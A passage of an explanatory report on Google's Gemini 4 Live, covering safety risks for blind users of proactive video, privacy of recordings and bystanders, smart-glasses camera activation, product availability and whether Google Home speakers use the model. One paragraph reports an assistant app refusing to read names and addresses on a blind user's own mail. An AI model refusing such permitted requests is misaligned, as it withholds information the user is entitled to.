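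Some studies in this field also test sighted people. *I Can See Forever!* (2025) recruited five people who were almost completely blind and three sighted people in blindfolds. Sighted volunteers are easier to find, but they have little practice using a cane or finding their way by sound, so they may struggle for different reasons than blind people.

### Why do wrong descriptions, late warnings and silence carry different risks?

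A confident wrong description is dangerous when nothing else contradicts it. Suppose someone needs 200 mg of a medicine and has 200 mg tablets, but the assistant reads the label as 100 mg. They would take two tablets and get twice the right dose. They do have time to check before taking the tablets, by asking again from another angle or calling a human interpreter. The assistant can help by reporting that the label is blurred, which gives them a reason to check.

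An accurate warning about a step is useless if it comes too late, so better image recognition won't help. An interpreter who listens in can't help either, because a person also needs time to notice the danger and speak. A cane finds the step about a pace ahead, with no network delay. So it makes sense that Google warns against using Guided Vision to detect obstacles, and that Aira kept its pilot away from outdoor navigation.

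Silence is harder to interpret. It can mean that there is no obstacle, that the model missed one, that the camera is pointing at the ceiling, or that the connection has dropped. A blind user can't look at the screen to find out which.

Silence can also reassure people too much. Suppose one doorway in ten has a step, and the model misses one step in five. Out of 100 doorways, it will warn the user at eight and stay silent at 92, two of which will have a step. A person who walks through 50 doorways without a warning will meet about one step that the model missed. If they have stopped using their cane, they are in more danger than they would be without the assistant.

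An app could play a quiet tick while usable pictures are arriving, so that the user knows the camera and connection are working even when the assistant is silent. The model could still miss something.

Letting the model speak more often can reduce missed hazards, but the extra speech is a bigger problem for blind people than for others because they use their hearing to get around. One of Chang and colleagues' participants found a building's entrance partly by listening for people coming in, and frequent remarks could drown out a sound like that, or an approaching car.

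### How could the model be tested for these risks?

Two benchmarks from 2026 test something close to these situations. *VIABench* (2026) uses videos from blind people. In one task, the model watches a video as it plays and must warn, without being asked, of hazards such as steps, obstacles and the edge of the pavement. In another, it must answer questions such as what colour the traffic light is now, using only what it has seen up to that point.

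In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models handle everyday perception, predict risks and step in. They also trained a small model for these tasks, which improved on several of them, but unevenly. They concluded that a useful assistant needs good timing and restraint as well as good vision. Both benchmarks came out before Gemini 4 Live, so neither includes it.

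A blind user needs to know how often Gemini 4 Live misreads a dose, how many steps it misses, and how late its warnings are. Google's model card is the natural place to look for a safety evaluation, but general safety tests mostly check whether a model produces harmful content or helps with dangerous requests.

### What happens to the video?

Which privacy rules apply to the video depends on whose app is using the camera. In Gemini Live, the user deals directly with Google. If they use another company's app built on the Live API, that company may also record the video and keep it under its own rules. The company's privacy policy then matters as much as Google's terms for developers, which are separate from Google's terms for the Gemini app.

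Before pointing a camera at anything private, users should check the current terms for how long Google keeps recordings, whether its staff or contractors can watch them, and whether Google trains models on them. Developers should check whether these terms differ between free and paid use.

When a long session drops older frames, the model can no longer use them, but this doesn't delete any recording that Google or the developer has made.

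Under the *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* for its 2025 testers, Aira shares session recordings and other user information with its AI partner to train the model. Testers have a limited time after each session to withhold the recording. They can leave the programme at any time, but Aira warns that information they have already provided will probably remain in use.

The terms also rule out sensitive material, such as financial information. That is hard for a blind person to obey. Aira suggests using the assistant to read mail, but someone who can't see an envelope may not know it contains a bank statement until the camera has captured it and the assistant has read it.

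Refusing to read private text isn't a good solution either. The app in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study sometimes refused to read out names and addresses on letters, but at other times read out salaries and the full names on medical labels. If the letter belongs to the user, a refusal withholds information that a sighted person would get by opening it.

Human supervision involves a similar trade-off, because the interpreter who catches a wrong dose also sees the user's bathroom cabinet. Some users will gladly accept this, especially if they already use Aira's human service, but others may prefer an AI because no stranger is watching.

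### What about people who never agreed to be filmed?

Requiring the user's permission protects the person holding the phone but not the people in front of it. When our restaurant switches on its tablet, the restaurant gives permission, but its guests appear in the pictures.

Proactive video makes this worse because the camera has to be on before anything happens. A person who asks "What's this?" may need only a few seconds of video. At one frame per second, the restaurant's tablet sends 36,000 images in a ten-hour day, and many of them will show people just walking past. The microphone also picks up their conversations.

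The restaurant could put up a sign, point the camera away from the street, and send frames only when something moves near the door. A blind person with a phone has fewer options, because they can't see who is in the picture and can't realistically ask everyone in a shop for permission.

There is a good argument for letting blind people film anyway, because sighted people can see everyone in the shop without asking and a ban on cameras would deny blind people the same information. The objection is that an assistant, unlike a person's eyes, sends recordings to a company. An assistant that deleted each frame after describing it, or ran entirely on the phone, would largely meet that objection.

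Face recognition makes the conflict worse. A blind person might well want to know that a friend is approaching, but the assistant would have to analyse strangers' faces to recognise the friend. Danielsen reports that Aira's assistant might not identify people at all, because the privacy questions were still unresolved.

Aira left Illinois and Texas out of its pilot because of differences in privacy law. Both states restrict the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, which may be why. A related Aira programme, which collects call recordings to improve the AI, was not open in the UK because of data privacy rules, according to Double Tap.

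### Can Gemini switch on the camera in smart glasses?

In October 2026, Google was working on a feature that would let Gemini turn on the camera in glasses running Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and smart glasses. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's next Gemini trick could change how you use Android XR glasses*, found text about the feature in the code of the Google app. According to this text, Gemini can turn on the camera when it detects that the wearer is asking about their surroundings, for example "What kind of plant am I looking at?"

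Unlike proactive video, this requires the wearer to ask something first. But Gemini decides whether the question needs the camera, and it can get that wrong. The text includes instructions for when the camera comes on unexpectedly, and a warning that a noise resembling "Hey Gemini" could start a conversation by accident. If both mistakes happened together, an overheard question could turn on the camera when the wearer hadn't spoken to Gemini.

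Wearers would be able to turn off automatic activation in the settings. They could then start the camera by pressing a button twice or saying "turn the camera on".

Whether Google has released the feature is unconfirmed. Code in an app shows what a company is working on, but Gangwar warns that features found this way may never reach the public. McNeal lists Samsung's glasses among the products that receive Gemini 4 Live, but doesn't mention automatic activation.

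If Google does release it, a blind wearer will need to hear when the camera starts and stops, because an indicator light won't help them. Companies can overlook the need for audible alerts. ChatGPT's live video mode displayed a warning not to use it for live navigation, but Chang and colleagues found that the message disappeared quickly and that screen readers, which read a phone's display aloud, couldn't access it. A sound from the glasses could also alert people nearby that they are on camera.

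## Which products had these features by early December 2026?

By 6 December 2026, Google had begun bringing Gemini 4 Live to the Gemini app, Search Live and three developer tools, but it offered proactive video only to developers. Samsung's smart glasses were reportedly due on 10 December. Google's smart speakers and displays were also getting a faster version of Gemini Live, but Google hadn't said that it ran on the new model.

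The table covers the products McNeal lists for Gemini 4 Live. They all get the faster model, so the middle columns show three other features: camera or screen input, visual responses, and proactive video. "Rolling out" means Google is switching users over in stages, so some may not have the model yet. "Not announced" means the launch reports don't mention the feature for that product.

| Product | Who can use it | Camera or screen input | Visual responses | Proactive video | Status on 6 December |
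|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | The public | Yes | Not announced | Not announced | Rolling out since 2 December |
| Search Live | The public | Yes, camera | Yes | Not announced | Model in use since 2 December; visuals rolling out over several weeks |
| Google AI Studio | Developers | Yes | Not announced | Yes, if turned on | Rolling out since 2 December |
| Live API | Developers | Yes | Not announced | Preview, if turned on | Rolling out since 2 December |
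| Antigravity | Developers | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Rolling out since 2 December |
| Samsung's smart glasses | People who buy them | Likely, camera | Not announced | Not announced | Announced; reportedly due on 10 December |

### What do ordinary users get?

Users of the Gemini app may not notice the switch, because Gemini Live keeps its name. McNeal says that the new translation model in Google Meet is for paying subscribers but mentions no such rule for the app, so the app probably doesn't require a subscription.

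The app will also offer new voices with accents from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil, though the model works in other countries too. McNeal doesn't say which languages the voices speak, so an Indian voice might speak English, Hindi or both. It is unclear whether the voices arrived with the model on 2 December or will come later.

Search Live was already running on Gemini 4 Live on launch day, according to Schwartz, but its visual responses will take some weeks to reach everyone. Someone who asks it to compare vacuum cleaners in early December may hear the new voice without seeing a comparison table. Schwartz says Search Live previously ran on "Gemini 3.8" but doesn't specify whether this was the standard or the Extended Thinking version, so it isn't clear how much faster it should seem to users.

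Gmail and Keep, Google's note-taking app, may still be using the older model. Li reported in September that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powered spoken features in both, and neither is on McNeal's December list.

The Google Translate app and Google Meet don't use Gemini 4 Live either, because they get its sibling model, Gemini 4 Live Translate. Faster translation in those products doesn't show how quickly Gemini 4 Live answers questions.

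### What do developers get?

Developers get the model through Google AI Studio and the Live API. Artificial Analysis had tested it by 6 December, so at least some people outside Google could use it by then.

Developers can also choose from many more voices than app users can. McNeal reports that Google is adding more than 2,000 preset voices to AI Studio and the Live API, along with "custom voice replication", which presumably copies a particular person's voice. Our restaurant could give its telephone assistant a preset voice or a copy of the owner's. McNeal doesn't say how Google checks that the owner has agreed to this.

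Antigravity is Google's coding tool, in which developers give programming tasks to AI agents. McNeal doesn't explain what the voice model does there, though a developer could plausibly use it to describe a bug aloud while looking at the code. TrustList's summary of Google's model card also lists Antigravity, so it seems to belong on the list.

### When do the smart glasses arrive?

McNeal lists "Samsung's intelligent eyewear" among the places where people can find Gemini 4 Live, but if the reported date of 10 December is right, nobody could buy the glasses when that article came out. TrustList's summary of the model card omits the glasses, which is consistent with their not being on sale yet.

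It is unknown whether the glasses will launch with the automatic camera activation that Google was working on in October. The launch reports also don't list the countries where the glasses will go on sale or specify whether every Gemini feature will work at launch.

### Is proactive video in any consumer app?

No launch report describes proactive video in a consumer app. Schwartz quotes Google as adding "proactive video for developers", and McNeal describes it the same way. The Gemini app, Search Live and the glasses get the model, but none is known to use proactive video.

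The description attached to Google's announcement by Li and Crew mentions "proactive video, and intelligent eyewear" side by side in a list of topics, which also includes translation and the 2,000 voices. This doesn't mean that the glasses will speak unprompted.

People can use proactive video through another company's app, as Aira's testers do. They can probably also try it in AI Studio, since the website doesn't require programming. Guided Vision, the camera feature for blind users, is a consumer product, but Google hasn't said whether it uses proactive video.

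Google Home has a similar feature for security cameras. In May 2026, Google (2026) announced in its release notes that a camera could trigger an automation when it sees an event the owner has described in ordinary words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin". A household could use this to turn on the garden lights whenever a raccoon appears.

This feature controls devices but, unlike proactive video, doesn't start a conversation about the raccoon. Google introduced it more than six months before Gemini 4 Live, so it can't have originally run on that model.

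*Google Home Rolls Out Huge Fall 2026 Update* (Kellen, 2026), an article on the news site Droid Life, reports that users had also complained about false alerts from the cameras. Google responded by making the boundaries of the cameras' activity zones more precise, so that passing cars and stray animals outside a zone would trigger fewer notifications. Proactive video will have the same problem if it reaches consumer apps, and a spoken interruption is harder to ignore than a phone notification.

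### What changed on Google Home devices?

Gemini for Home is replacing Google Assistant as the voice assistant on Google's speakers and displays. It responds to single commands, such as "Hey Google, turn off the lights". Subscribers can also say "Hey Google, let's chat" to start a longer conversation in Gemini Live, and a chime signals that it has begun.

Google announced an upgrade to this conversation feature on 17 November, as part of a larger autumn update. It promised "faster Gemini performance" in the description of its post *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026). A day later, mobiFlip's *Google kündigt schnelleres Gemini Live für Smart Home an* (2026) reported that Gemini Live would get a new architecture, which Google called much faster.

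Besides the speed, the upgrade lets people do everyday tasks without leaving the conversation. Someone discussing a curry recipe with Gemini Live can now ask for a 12-minute timer for the rice, have Gemini turn up the kitchen lights, and go back to asking about spices. According to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026), they can also add reminders during a chat.

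Neither mobiFlip nor Keverenge says how many seconds the upgrade saves or what "architecture" means here. Google may have changed the model, shortened the route between the speaker and its servers, or combined two previously separate systems for conversations and commands. Any of these could make a conversation feel faster.

mobiFlip warned that Google had promised the upgrade only "soon", which could mean 2027. It came much earlier. On 25 November, Google's release notes said that the improved Gemini Live would roll out "over the coming weeks", as reprinted in *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026). In early December, then, two households with the same speaker and subscription could have different versions.

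### Which devices and subscriptions qualify?

The November notes don't list devices for the improved version. The best guide is the list of devices that can use Gemini Live at all:

| Device | Can it use Gemini Live? |
|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker | Yes |
| Nest Audio | Yes |
| Nest Mini (2nd generation) | Yes |
| Nest Hub (2nd generation) | Yes |
| Nest Hub Max | Yes |
| Google Home Mini (1st generation) | Yes, since July 2026 |
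| Nest Hub (1st generation) | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Original Google Home | No, as of June 2026 |
| Google Home Max | No, as of June 2026 |
| Nest Wifi point | No, as of June 2026 |
| Speakers from other companies | No, as of June 2026 |

The exclusions come from a June copy of Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google also excluded the first-generation Home Mini and Nest Hub at that time, but began adding them a month later, according to *Google expands Gemini Live to some of its oldest smart speakers* (McNeal, 2026). The other exclusions may also have changed since June, and owners of those devices can check Google's current list.

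Gemini Live on these devices requires Google Home Premium, a subscription that mobiFlip lists at 10 euros a month. The upgrade is still only for subscribers, according to the full headline of *Gemini Live is Google Home's next upgrade project* (Diaz, 2026).

Google Home Premium has a Standard and an Advanced plan, and the Standard plan should be enough for Gemini Live. Google's help page lists only "Google Home Premium" as the requirement for Gemini Live, but lists the Advanced plan for searching camera footage.

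Gemini for Home is still in early access, so a subscription alone isn't enough. TechRadar's *Google is expanding Gemini Live to first-gen smart speakers and displays* reported in July that owners of the older devices needed both the subscription and early access. An August copy of Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* lists 20 countries where people could join, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan.

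Of the six countries whose accents are coming to the Gemini app, only the United States and the United Kingdom are on that list. Unless Google has added Brazil since August, a person there could use Gemini 4 Live on a phone, with a Brazilian voice, but not Gemini Live on a speaker at home.

In June, Gemini for Home also required a personal Google account and did not support accounts from an employer. In May, it excluded children's accounts that parents manage through Google's Family Link service.

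Joining early access switches every compatible speaker and display in the home to Gemini, and Google says the home can't switch back to Google Assistant. Keverenge reports that Google will retire Assistant from smart home devices in August 2027 anyway.

### Why do the lights respond faster too?

Google sped up ordinary commands at about the same time as Gemini Live, which makes the two changes easy to confuse. The release notes of 25 November list them separately:

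| | Gemini Live upgrade | Faster commands |
|---|---|---|
| **What a person says** | "Hey Google, let's chat" | "Hey Google, turn off the lights" |
| **What improved** | Speed and flow of conversation; timers and device control during a chat | Response to common smart home commands |
| **Status on 25 November** | Rolling out over the coming weeks | Fully rolled out |
| **Subscription** | Google Home Premium | None |

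Someone without a subscription may therefore notice that the lights go off sooner, but this doesn't mean they have the new Gemini Live. The changes overlap only when a subscriber asks to turn off the lights during a chat, in which case Gemini Live handles the request.

In April 2026, Google said that controlling lights or plugs could be up to 1.5 seconds faster because it had improved how it processed commands and the layout of a home. It made further improvements to commands, alarms and timers in May. On 11 November, six days before Google announced the Gemini Live upgrade, *Gemini for Home Update* (Tim, 2026) reported another large update with many speed improvements.

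The April saving is almost twice the 0.79-second difference between Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live in Artificial Analysis' test. Google attributed the saving to better processing of commands and announced the move to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, a week later. A large gain in speed on a Home device therefore does not prove that Google has changed the model.

### Do Home devices run Gemini 4 Live?

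It is unclear whether the Home upgrade is connected to Gemini 4 Live. Google announced the upgrade 15 days before Gemini 4 Live and began releasing it a week before. The November release notes describe a "faster and more natural" Gemini Live but don't name a model.

The dates don't rule out a connection, because companies can use a model in their own products before they announce it. The Home upgrade was also due to continue rolling out for several weeks, past the launch of Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, so Google could have changed models during the rollout.

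The missing model name is weak evidence against a connection. If Google had put Gemini 4 Live on its speakers in November, it could hardly have named the model publicly a week before the launch. Google also doesn't always name models in its Home notes. It named Gemini 3.1 on 5 May, when it upgraded the whole assistant, but three weeks later it mentioned only "a number of model updates". Google also warns that it writes the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need corrections.

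Google's statements after 2 December are more informative because it no longer had anything to keep secret. McNeal's list of products with Gemini 4 Live includes Antigravity, a coding tool, and a pair of glasses that weren't yet on sale, but not Google Home. TrustList's summary of the model card doesn't mention Home either. Google's speakers are a much more familiar place to talk to Gemini than Antigravity, so the list would probably have included them if they were already using the model.

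The topic labels on Google's posts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Google filed the November post under "Google Nest", its smart home brand, and the December post under developer tools, Search, Translate and Gemini models. The missing Nest label in December doesn't settle the matter, because that post also has no label for the Gemini app, which certainly gets Gemini 4 Live.

A model older than Gemini 4 Live could also explain the upgrade. One improvement Google announced is that people can more easily set a timer in the middle of a conversation. Moving the speakers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to Gemini 3.8 Live would have that effect, because 3.8 Live can keep talking during a tool call. It isn't clear whether Home devices had already switched in September, when the Gemini app changed models.

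Asking the speaker which model it uses wouldn't settle the question. Google suggests asking the assistant what it is, but only to check whether a home has moved from Google Assistant to Gemini. According to TrustList, Gemini 4 Live's knowledge ends in January 2025, almost two years before its release. The model might therefore be unable to give its own name unless Google has supplied it separately, and an older model could give the wrong name.

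The 0.39-second figure is not yet a reliable guide to response speed on Home devices. Even if they run Gemini 4 Live, Google may use a different thinking level from the one Artificial Analysis tested. The figure also excludes delays from a speaker's microphone, loudspeaker and Wi-Fi connection.

Google says it updates Google Home every couple of weeks, so the next release notes could come around 9 December. If they mention Gemini 4 Live, that will confirm which model Home devices use, but someone would still have to time a speaker to find out how fast it answers.
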